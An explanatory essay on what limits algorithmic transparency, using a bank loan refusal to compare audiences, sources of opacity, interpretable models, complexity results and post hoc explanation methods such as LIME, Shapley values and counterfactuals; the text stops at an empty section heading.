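# What Determines How Much Transparency About an Algorithm Is Achievable

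## What transparency about an algorithm is, and what stands in its way

Algorithmic transparency is the degree to which people can get understandable, usable information about an algorithm. It matters because software now helps decide who gets a loan, a job or parole, often by a process that the people concerned cannot see. How much anyone can find out varies greatly. A clerk can work through a simple credit scorecard by hand, whereas the engineers who build a large language model (the kind of program behind today's chatbots) cannot fully explain why it produced one sentence and not another.

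Consider a bank that refuses a loan. An employee types the applicant's income, date of birth and home address into a program. The program returns a risk value of 0.794, which the bank regards as high, and the bank turns the applicant down. Four people then ask how the program works. The applicant wants to know what counted against her and whether she can change it. The loan officer wants to know what 0.794 means and how far to rely on it. A regulator wants to know whether the program links a foreign place of birth with high risk, which would suggest discrimination. A journalist wants to know whether the bank refuses people from some neighbourhoods more than others, and has only what applicants are willing to share. An answer that satisfies one of them may be useless to the other three. Most of this scene comes from Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, who developed it from a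 loan example in the work of Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*

### Models, training and parameters

An algorithm is a finite series of steps for solving a problem. In the bank's case, the word could refer to either the model or the learning algorithm. The model is the part of the program that turns inputs (income, date of birth, address) into an output (the risk value). Programmers can write a model by hand, as a set of rules. In machine learning, they instead write a learning algorithm, which builds the model from examples.

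The examples here are past borrowers, with a record of who repaid. Suppose the model is a weighted sum:

risk = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × missed payments

The numbers b, w₁ and w₂ are the model's parameters, which the learning algorithm sets during training. It compares the model's output for past borrowers with what those borrowers did, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until further adjustments bring no improvement. A neural network arranges many such sums in layers, applies a simple nonlinear step after each sum, and uses the results of one layer as the inputs to the next. Large language models are neural networks with billions of parameters.

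Developers choose the kind of model, the learning algorithm and the training data, but training normally sets the values of the parameters. For that reason, Zednik argues, developers do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem. Machine learning owes much of its success to this, since training can find solutions that nobody would have thought of, but it also means that a developer can have a working model without knowing how it works. Developers can usually read every parameter, but this tells them little about how the model works, because the parameters interact nonlinearly and many networks form internal representations of abstract properties that do not correspond to individual parameters. Publishing the learning algorithm helps even less. People need an account of the model, and the learning algorithm shows only how data became that model, as Ansgar Koene and colleagues point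 out in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019).

The model is one part of an algorithmic system, which also includes the data, code, rules and people that turn an output into a decision. A value of 0.794 leads to a refusal only when a cut-off rule or a manager acts on it. The bank that uses the program on applicants (the deployer) may not know it well, because a different firm (the developer) often built it.

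### Transparent to whom, and for what

Transparency is best understood as relative to an audience and a purpose. A system is transparent when relevant information about it is available to the audience in a form they understand well enough for the purpose. Opacity also depends on the audience. Zednik starts from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys's definition, in which a system is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the agent could cite to explain the output.

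Which elements are relevant depends on a person's job. The employee at the counter needs to know that the date of birth is entered as year, month, day, and little else. The officer who makes the decision needs to know that 0.794 means high risk. An engineer told by the regulator to remove a bias needs to know which variables in the model to change. Tomsett and colleagues add a group that is easy to forget, the earlier borrowers whose records were used to train the model. They may not know that the model exists, and they would probably want to know what information it holds about them.

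These people also ask different kinds of questions, which Zednik separates using a scheme that David Marr devised for cognitive science. Explaining *what* a system does means giving the function f from inputs to outputs, such as the risk value for each combination of income, birth date and address. Explaining *why* it does so means identifying the regularity in the world, f′, that f tracks, such as a tendency of people on low incomes to repay late. In an old and probably apocryphal story, a neural network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs, but it was tracking the weather, because all the friendly tanks had stood in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud. A complete list of its inputs and outputs on those photographs would have shown no mistake. For the applicant and the regulator, transparency therefore often means examining the world the model learned from more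 than the model itself.

Not everyone uses the word this way. Tomsett and colleagues use "transparency" for the amount of information a system provides about its workings and training data, and "interpretability" for what a given person can make of it. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), calls transparency a property of a system, but the property is that stakeholders receive relevant information, so it still depends on the audience. The word can also have an opposite sense. *Varieties of Transparency*, by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, contrasts seeing into a technology with seeing through it, as people do when a tool works so smoothly that they stop noticing it. A loan officer would not notice a program that was transparent in this second sense, but that is not the transparency an applicant wants.

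The case for the relational definition is practical. According to *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), treating transparency as a property of a system in isolation results in token disclosure that serves no particular purpose. Under the relational definition, a bank could still pick an undemanding audience and an easy purpose and declare itself transparent, but it would have to name them, and others could then dispute the choice. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) also requires that the information connect with people's lives and make action possible. The relational definition already covers this for the applicant, because her purpose is to contest the refusal or do better next time, and information that helps with neither is not sufficient for that purpose.

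### Disclosure and explanation

Disclosure means handing over information, whether or not the recipient can understand it. An explanation is an account of why a system gave an output or how it generally behaves. A bank can provide either without the other.

Disclosure without explanation is the more familiar failure, and it takes two forms. One is a vague description. The European Parliamentary Research Service quotes a patent whose software "uses machine learning techniques to train one or more models", which is accurate but would fit thousands of products. The other is release of the complete model. An expert with the same input data could then reproduce the refusal exactly without being able to say why it happened.

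An algorithm's decision can also be explained without disclosing its code. Someone who suspects that a bank refused them a loan because of their birthplace can resubmit the application with only the birthplace changed, then with only the income changed, and so on, to see which change leads to approval. This requires only black-box access, which is the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. The method can miss factors that matter only in combination, because nobody can try every combination.

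Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, for example that this application failed mainly because of two late payments last year. A global explanation covers the system's overall behaviour, for example that income and missed payments carry the most weight across all applicants. The Fair Isaac Corporation already gives American consumers a form of local explanation by reporting the top factors behind each person's FICO credit score. Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. The applicant may learn from a global explanation that income matters most on average, even though income had nothing to do with her refusal. The journalist could collect a hundred sound local explanations and still miss a pattern of discrimination that shows only when someone compares refusal rates between groups.

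### Seven things to be transparent about

"How does it work?" also leaves open what "it" is. The same parliamentary study lists seven things about which people might demand transparency. In lending they would look like this:

1. Data: where the records of past borrowers came from, and whether they represent the people who apply now.
2. Algorithms: what an outside reviewer finds on reading the code, or on testing the model with applications whose proper outcome is known.
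3. Goals: whether the bank set the system up to reduce defaults, raise profit or widen access to credit, and which goal wins when they conflict.
4. Outcomes: how many people the bank refused last year, and how many of those it accepted failed to repay.
5. Compliance: whether the bank has met the transparency duties it is already under, with data to back up its report.
6. Influence: whether anyone has bent the results, as when a loan-comparison site ranks a lender first because the lender paid.
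7. Usage: which personal data the system draws on, and whether the bank will use this application to retrain the model.

Only the second item concerns the model's inner workings, and part of it can be disclosed without examining them. According to the study, calls for transparency are usually not about exposing those workings. A bank with an extremely complicated model can still state its goals, report how many applications it refuses and say what data it uses, so the model's complexity does not excuse silence on those points.

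The audience can also vary for each item. The study distinguishes among the general public, regulatory staff, outside analysts and accredited researchers. If the training data includes borrowers' records, for example, publishing them would violate the borrowers' privacy, but independent data scientists could examine the records in private and publish only their conclusions.

### Three sources of opacity

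The most widely used account of the obstacles to transparency comes from the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three forms of opacity in 2016. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) summarises them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy (the gap between people who write code and people who do not), and the opacity that machine-learning algorithms produce at scale. Burrell separated them because each needs a different remedy, as the loan example shows.

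The bank may know how its program works but refuse to say, because competitors might copy it or applicants might game it. Because this deliberate opacity is a choice, the bank can reverse it, as can a court or a legislature that imposes a duty to disclose. The program doesn't have to be made public. A regulator can have trusted experts inspect it under a duty of confidence, at some risk of leaks.

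Suppose the bank releases everything and the model is simple, but the applicant cannot read code. No disclosure law will help her further. She needs a plain-language explanation, some education in how such systems work, or a go-between such as a consumer organisation or a journalist with technical help. The go-between is often the cheapest option, because one competent reader can serve thousands of applicants.

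Finally, suppose the program is a large neural network. Even an expert with full access and ample time cannot say why it returned 0.794. This difficulty is called technical opacity. The technical remedies are to use a simpler model, compute explanations by a separate method, or test the network's behaviour without explaining its workings. The European Parliamentary Research Service considered such testing feasible even where explaining how a system reaches its outcomes is not. A law requiring the bank to publish the network's parameters would end the secrecy, but the applicant still would not know why the network returned that number.

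Other papers classify opacity differently. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes proprietary opacity from "complexity opacity", which defeats lay people and often experts. This is simpler, but it puts what an expert could explain to a lay person in the same category as what the expert doesn't understand either. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) keeps power structures and processing methods as two sources of opacity and adds a "deep" kind, which concerns what information the data contain and whether an analysis of that would survive new methods or additional data. Deep opacity is a difficulty for privacy, but it is less pressing for someone who wants a reason for a refusal. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* extends the scheme to the oversight of AI companies and adds, among other kinds, the opacity that arises when the system under scrutiny behaves strategically.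 Burrell's three kinds remain the most useful for a single decision such as the loan, because a different party has to act on each.

### What sets the limit

Several obstacles can limit transparency at once, and the most restrictive one determines how much is achievable. A simple model doesn't help the applicant if the bank keeps it secret, and disclosing a model helps her little if no expert can follow it. Money and effort spent on any obstacle except the most restrictive one achieve almost nothing. How transparent a given algorithm can be therefore depends on which factor limits it most (the form of the model, the system around it, the audience and its purpose, or the owner's right to withhold) and whether anyone can change that factor.

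Some of these obstacles can change. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) separates accidental opacity from opacity inherent in the model, and proposes to reduce the former, set bounds on the latter, and rely on institutional oversight for what remains. Sources disagree about how fixed that remainder is. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), any system based on neural networks is opaque in principle as well as in practice. Humphreys also recognised an "essential" opacity, where an agent cannot know the relevant elements at all, but Zednik reads this impossibility as a practical one that depends on the agent's limited time, money and computing power. Better methods of analysis let the agent learn more with the same resources, so they can reduce what is unknowable even if they never eliminate it. The practical reading is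 safer to work with because it leaves research to determine how much opacity can be removed, instead of settling the question by definition.

Financial firms are adopting deep learning and language models, and the Bank for International Settlements warns in *Managing explanations* (2025) that the limited explainability of such models poses significant challenges for the firms and their regulators. Yet a lender usually has some choice of model. A rule that pushed it towards a simpler one might reduce accuracy, and worse predictions harm borrowers too. But if a simpler model would have worked as well, the bank is partly responsible for the technical opacity of a loan refusal.

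## How the form of a model decides what can be read from it directly

### A model that fits on a card

Suppose the bank drops its program and scores applications by hand. Every applicant starts with 100 points. The clerk subtracts 30 for a late payment in the past year and another 30 if debts exceed 40% of income, and the bank approves anyone with at least 60. Both deductions apply to our applicant, so she scores 40 and the bank refuses the loan. If only one applied, she would score 70 and get the loan.

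The applicant can see from the card that paying down her debts would be enough, and that she need not wait for the late payment to pass out of the twelve-month window. The loan officer can see that the card produces only three scores (100, 70 and 40), so the bank could set the cut-off at 50 or 70 without changing any decisions. The regulator can confirm that the card deducts no points for place of birth. None of them can tell from the card why it deducts 30 points for a late payment, or whether people who score 40 default more often, and they would need the lending records to find out.

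A scorecard is a linear model with few terms and whole-number weights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) mentions a criminological scorecard from 1928 that gave people risk points for being a "recent immigrant", which shows that a readable model can still be objectionable. The Fair Isaac Corporation uses logistic regression, a similar model, for its FICO credit scores, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the company gave interpretability as a reason for the choice.

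### Three tests of readability

Lipton breaks "readable" into three tests. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can state. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution. The scorecard passes the first two tests easily. The scorecard would also pass the third if the bank had fitted the points to past loans with a standard linear method.

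According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), the three tests are nested, so any simulatable model also passes the other two. This seems too simple, because a clerk could apply a card that subtracts 30 points for a high value of "variable 7" even if nobody knew what variable 7 measured.

Parts of a model with familiar names can mislead too. Lipton points out that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. The weight is easy to read, but it does not describe the effect of vaccination alone.

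Lipton also argues that no family of models is inherently interpretable. A linear model with thousands of terms, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The comparisons below therefore assume models of typical size.

### From a single tree to a neural network

A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a decision. Unlike on the card, a factor in a tree has no fixed weight. A late payment takes 30 points off any applicant's score on the card, but in a tree it may matter only for people with high debts and a short job history. Individual decisions remain easy to trace, because the clerk follows one path from top to bottom. The whole tree gets harder to check as it gets deeper. A tree six questions deep has at most 64 end points, but one twenty deep can have more than a million. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues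 (2026) capped their trees at a depth of six for this reason in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. The applicant could still get her reason from a much deeper tree, but the regulator could not check all of it.

Generalised additive models extend the scorecard in a different direction. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) gives their form as

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

where each piece is a curve, or a surface for a pair of inputs, that a person can look at on a chart. The risk attached to income, say, might drop steeply at first and then level off. Mental arithmetic is no longer practical, but every part keeps its meaning. The price is that such a model cannot represent a pattern that depends on many inputs at once.

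An ensemble of decision trees is harder to read directly than a single tree. A random forest averages the results of many trees, often hundreds, while gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. A person could read any one of these trees, but a decision to refuse a loan comes from combining the paths through all of them, and no single path is the reason for it. The individual questions, like whether debts are above 40% of income, still mean something, which helps methods that compute explanations afterwards, such as Shapley values.

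Even the individual parts of a neural network are hard to interpret, because often no ordinary word describes what a layer computes. Lipton adds that developers also can't guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. A network of the usual size therefore fails all three tests.

### Measuring the difficulty

The discussion so far rests on impressions of what a reader can follow. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) instead compares classes of models by how much computation it takes to answer a precise question about a decision. For a given question, one class counts as more interpretable than another if finding the answer takes less computation.

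They treat a model as a function from n yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. The loan card fits this description with the inputs "late payment" and "high debt". Add a third, "born abroad", which carries no points. Their questions are then:

- Minimum change: how few inputs must change to reverse the decision? For the refused applicant the answer is one.
- Minimum sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of her inputs that guarantees the result, whatever the others are? Here it is the late payment and the high debt together, since her place of birth makes no difference.
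- Checking a reason: does a proposed set of inputs guarantee the result? A letter that blamed the late payment alone would fail, because the bank approves people with a late payment and low debts.
- Counting: if some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the rest lead to approval? With a late payment, two of the remaining four do.

Anyone can answer these questions for three inputs by listing the cases. With 100 yes-or-no inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible applicants, about 10³⁰, and no computer can list them all. Answering the questions then depends on whether the form of the model allows a shortcut.

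In a linear model, each input changes the total by a fixed amount regardless of the others. One can therefore find the fewest inputs that would change the decision by ranking them by how strongly they push towards the present decision and flipping them in that order until it changes. The same ranking yields the smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are.

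A network has no such general shortcut, because it can reproduce any logical formula. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, the common nonlinear step relu(z) = max(0, z) can compute "not x" as relu(1 − x) and "x₁ and x₂" as relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and every other logical formula can be built by combining these two operations. A fast method for counting any network's approvals would therefore also count the solutions of any logical formula, and counting those solutions is a standard example of an intractable problem.

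The table gives the results of Barceló and colleagues. "Polynomial" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, nobody knows a method that fast, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Problems marked NP or coNP are hard in this sense, those marked Σ₂ᵖ are harder still, and those marked #P are hard counting problems. A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may merge, with no question repeated along a path.

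| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

Neural networks are never easier to interpret than the other two and are usually harder, as is commonly believed. Linear models are easier than decision diagrams for finding a minimum sufficient reason but harder for counting, and the two tie on the other two questions. Surprisingly, finding a minimum sufficient reason is hard even for an ordinary decision tree. The path through a tree is always a sufficient reason, but it may include questions that made no difference, and finding the shortest possible reason is hard. The linear model's difficulty with counting matters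 less than it seems, because counting becomes manageable when the weights are small whole numbers, as on a scorecard. Good approximations also take little computation for linear models generally, though not for networks.

Barceló and colleagues also show that 6-layer networks are easier to explain than 36-layer networks. This result comes from a finer analysis of the minimum-change question, which limits the precision of the weights and adds a further assumption about complexity.

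These are worst-case results about computers. A network with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 possible cases, and a laptop can try them all. A program can quickly answer these questions about a linear model with 10,000 terms, but the model tells the applicant little. Barceló and colleagues do not offer their measure as the right definition of interpretability, and it covers only explanations of single decisions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to questions about a whole model, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends it to ensembles. Unless the common assumptions about complexity are wrong, no software will answer these questions both exactly and quickly for every large network, so explanation methods have to approximate or work only in favourable cases.

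### The case for using readable models

A developer can avoid that limit by not using a network. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should do this for high-stakes decisions. An explanation computed for a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. When the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as income and missed payments, complex models often predict no better than simple ones.

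Her explanation is that limited data rarely single out one best model. Many different models come close to the best accuracy. Together they are known as the Rashomon set, and if the set is large, it probably includes a model that people can read. The argument does not guarantee a readable model for any given dataset or show how to find one.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, supply a method of search. Their program, CORELS, looks for the list of if-then rules that minimises

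share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least half a percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the program discards whole groups of them once it can prove that none beats the best list so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no list of the permitted kind scores better on the training data than the one it returns.

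The paper compares its lists with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The data covered 6,907 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored before trial in 2013 and 2014, and the task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. A typical list predicted a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicted no new charge for everyone else. Over ten rounds of testing on people left out of the training data, the lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between rounds. Neither figure is impressive, since predicting no new charge for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time.

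COMPAS also requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, Rudin calculates, more than half of all surveys will contain a mistake. (The figure is about 73% if the mistakes are independent.)

COMPAS is a poor example of a complex model, so this comparison is weak evidence that simple models can replace complex ones, though people often cite it as proof. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published the model. It is opaque because the company chose not to publish it, not for technical reasons. Random forests, boosted models and several other methods did not significantly outperform the rule lists on the same data, which is better evidence. However, those methods had only 13 yes-or-no features to work with, which gives a complex model little room to do better.

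Both the lists and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges for Black people more often than for white people. COMPAS doesn't show how it reaches its predictions, but a critic can see from the lists that their gap must come through age, sex and criminal record, and can dispute whether a court should rely on those factors.

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation asked contest entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and her team won one of the prizes with an additive model instead of a black box.

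### What readability costs in accuracy

How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up depends on how accuracy is measured. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained seven kinds of model on two public problems, predicting which Portuguese students would fail and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. On both problems, the best black box's overall accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than the best interpretable model's. They also looked at only the 25% of cases that each model ranked highest, since a school can tutor only so many students and a county can inspect only so many houses. For students, the two kinds of model again did equally well. For houses, 85% of the black box's top picks were correct, against 78% for the best interpretable model. A gap of that size may not show up in overall accuracy,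 so a bank with money for only a few loans should compare models on the applicants it would accept.

The same study tested whether people understand interpretable models better. For each problem, 168 people who worked in education or real estate tried to predict a model's output and name its most important feature. They did no better with decision trees and linear models than with random forests, and they found the interpretable models more confusing. Many of those shown a tree chose the feature at the top as the most important. The test's design may partly explain these results, because everyone received a summary of which features mattered overall, which made the random forests less opaque, and some participants misread the question about the most important feature. The finding also concerns users who want to predict an output, whereas an auditor checking whether a model uses place of birth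 needs the full list of rules. Still, the study suggests that publishing a readable model does not ensure that its users understand it.

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin. Billa and colleagues report that a 2025 study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues found strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones, but says they lose accuracy where the outcome depends on interactions among many inputs. Boosted trees are usually the strongest rival on tabular data. They generally beat deep networks there, so a bank that insists on a deep network for a table of financial records may be giving up both readability and accuracy.

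Billa and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They compared the methods with one another and not with black boxes, so their results show how much accuracy a simpler readable model gives up compared with a richer one. The difference was considerable for predicting a quantity, such as the size of a loss. Additive models built by boosting and formulas found by automated search did best, and plain linear models were near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as default, most methods performed about equally well. The best method varied from dataset to dataset, and standard measures of a dataset's complexity did not predict which it would be, so a lender has to try several.

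### Images and free text

The case for readable models is weakest where individual inputs mean nothing on their own. "Debt above 40% of income" can explain why a loan was refused, but a short list of facts like "pixel 4,017 is dark" can't explain how an image was classified. Words are a little better, but the meaning of "late" in a description of a borrower depends on the sentence around it. Nobody has found a model for images or free text that is as simple as a scorecard and as accurate as a large network.

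Rudin accepts that sparse rules do not suit images and proposes a different kind of readability for them. She describes a bird-recognition network that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. Its accuracy was close to that of the ordinary networks its designers built it from. The comparisons are part of the network's calculation rather than an explanation added later. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and nobody can read that part as they would read a rule.

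As a compromise, a bank that wants to use applicants' letters could have a language model extract a few named facts, such as "has a job offer", and a scorecard that uses them to score the application. The applicant could then read the scorecard's rule and dispute a fact that was wrong, but she still could not find out why the language model had misread her letter.

### Readable rules that make no sense

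Being able to read a rule is also different from understanding the reason for it. In their law review article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas call a model inscrutable if people cannot work out its rules, and non-intuitive if people can work out the rules but cannot see why they should be relevant to the outcome.

Suppose training added a line to the card that subtracted 30 points for typing one's name in capital letters. The applicant could understand the rule and even obey it next time, but she would not know what capitals have to do with repaying a loan. She could not tell from the card whether the line reflected a real regularity or an accident of the data, or stood in for something the bank is not legally allowed to consider.

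Lipton describes a real model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The rule was easy to read and matched the data, because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively and more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that produced the pattern. People could notice the odd rule because the model was readable, but they needed medical knowledge from outside the model to explain it. Selbst and Barocas conclude that people often need both the model and an account of how and why the developers built it as they did, which a simpler model would not supply.

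### How much of the opacity is a choice

For the bank, technical opacity is largely a choice. Its data form a table of columns with plain meanings, its outcome is a yes or no, and the evidence suggests that a readable model would usually be almost as accurate. It would take more effort to build, however. Rudin concedes that readable models require expertise and computing time, and Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to keep a model small took significantly longer to train. Some of that effort can lead to better predictions. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions substantially.

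Commercial incentives work against interpretable models. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril as observing that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they could apply in their head. Kayser-Bril suggests requiring interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes, as Rudin had proposed for certain high-stakes decisions.

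When the input is images or free text, or when many factors interact, a developer may have to choose between a model that nobody can read and a considerably less accurate one. The developer can still disclose much else about the system, which is why Cofone and Strandburg (2026) call technical opacity "often overstated" in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*.

Rudin also has a milder proposal, which would let lenders use any model but require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The bank would have to try the alternatives, and the regulator could see how much accuracy the bank gained by using a less readable model.

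## Explanations computed for models too complex to read

A bank that uses a model nobody can read can still give a reason for each refusal. It runs a second program that feeds inputs to the model, records the outputs and computes an explanation of one decision, called a post hoc explanation. The program does not change the model and usually needs only black-box access, so it works on a neural network as well as on a scorecard. The best-known methods are LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations.

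These explanations are easiest to compare on a model small enough to check by hand. The model in this example uses two facts about an applicant to estimate the risk of default, and the bank approves any loan with a risk of up to 15%.

| Applicant has | Default risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5% | Approve |
| A late payment only | 10% | Approve |
| High debt only | 10% | Approve |
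| Both | 40% | Refuse |

Our applicant has both problems. Each alone adds 5 points to the basic 5% risk, so if their effects simply added up, her risk would be 15% and she would get the loan. The other 25 points arise only when the two problems occur together. A method that gives each factor a single number has to include those 25 points in the numbers for the individual factors.

### LIME: a simpler model fitted nearby

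*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes how LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) works. The program invents applicants who resemble the real one, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results. The weights of this linear model, called a surrogate, are the explanation. The surrogate's quality depends on how far its outputs are from the real model's, on average, across the invented applicants.

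If all four cases in the table count equally, the best linear fit is

risk ≈ −1.25 + 17.5 × late payment + 17.5 × high debt

The surrogate assigns 17.5 points to each factor, and its estimate is off by 6.25 points in every case. It gives someone with only one problem a risk of 16.25%, which is above the cut-off, although the real model gives 10%. Our applicant would wrongly conclude that she has to fix both problems.

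A narrower neighbourhood gives a different answer. If the program uses only the applicant and the two people who each differ from her in one respect, the surrogate fits all three exactly and each factor gets 30 points. It also gives a person with neither problem a risk of −20%. The model doesn't determine how wide the neighbourhood should be, so the person who runs LIME has to choose.

### Shapley values: dividing up the risk

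Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the applicant's features, and the winnings are the difference between her risk and a baseline. SHAP is the best-known family of programs for computing them. The method starts from the baseline risk, reveals her features one at a time, and notes how far each one moves the prediction. Since the result depends on the order, it averages over all possible orders. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, write the score of feature j as

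Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of features other than j, and d is the total number of features. v(J) is the model's average output when the features in J have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the baseline. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in J come before j.

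The example has only two orders. The table works through both for two baselines: an applicant with neither problem, and a population in which 90% of people have a late payment and, independently, 10% have high debt.

| Baseline | Order | Risk at each step | Late payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | Late payment first | 5 → 10 → 40 | 5 | 30 |
| Neither problem | Debt first | 5 → 10 → 40 | 30 | 5 |
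| | *Average* | | **17.5** | **17.5** |
| Population | Late payment first | 12.25 → 13 → 40 | 0.75 | 27 |
| Population | Debt first | 12.25 → 37 → 40 | 3 | 24.75 |
| | *Average* | | **1.9** | **25.9** |

The model and the applicant are the same in both halves of the table. Compared with someone with a clean record, her debt and her late payment account equally for the unfavorable result. Compared with the population, her debt accounts for nearly all of it, because almost everyone has a late payment.

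### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that alters the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar applicant who would have received the other decision. Günther and colleagues define the search as finding the smallest change v such that the decision for x + v differs from the decision for x. In the example, removing either the late payment or the high debt lowers the risk to 10%, and the bank approves the loan.

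Finding the smallest change requires a measure of distance, so somebody has to decide how much income counts as equal to one late payment. For a large network, finding the nearest such applicant is the intractable minimum-change problem described in the previous section, so most programs search by trial and error and return an applicant who is close but not necessarily the nearest.

The two sets of Shapley values and the counterfactual are all correct. One set compares the applicant with someone who has a clean record, the other compares her with borrowers in general, and the counterfactual shows what would have got her the loan. If the bank sent her only the comparison with borrowers in general, she would think the late payment hardly mattered, even though she would have got the loan without it.

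### How often the methods disagree

Explanation methods also disagree about real models. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, and 21 had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data about criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

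One neural network in the study predicted a defendant's COMPAS risk label from seven facts. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods, the two rankings of those facts by importance were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank highly the facts that the other ranked low. Disagreement was generally worse on the loan data, which had twenty features. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored patches of an image (a rank correlation of 0.90), but the scores from two methods that rated individual pixels were almost unrelated (0.001).

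Some of this disagreement is not due to flaws in the methods. Four of the six use gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. On the tabular data, the two that report this response directly agreed well with each other, as did the two that also account for the input's size. Agreement across the pairs was poor, as we would expect if each pair measures something different. But users seldom know which measure they need. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners, in 86% of responses the participants used arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

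Tests of which explanation is more faithful to the model can also conflict. One common test keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the output stays the same. Another deletes those features and checks whether the output changes. The explanation "she had a late payment" does well on the deletion test, because deleting the late payment lowers the risk from 40% to 10%. It does badly on the first test, because keeping only the late payment also lowers the risk to 10%. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that an auditor has to justify the choice of test by what the explanation is for.

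Another remedy is to score groups of features as well as single features. A bank could report 5 points for each problem and 25 for having both. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions if some features are correlated, and that scores for groups of features can succeed. This makes the explanation longer, since twenty features form 190 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

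### What a feature's score cannot tell anyone

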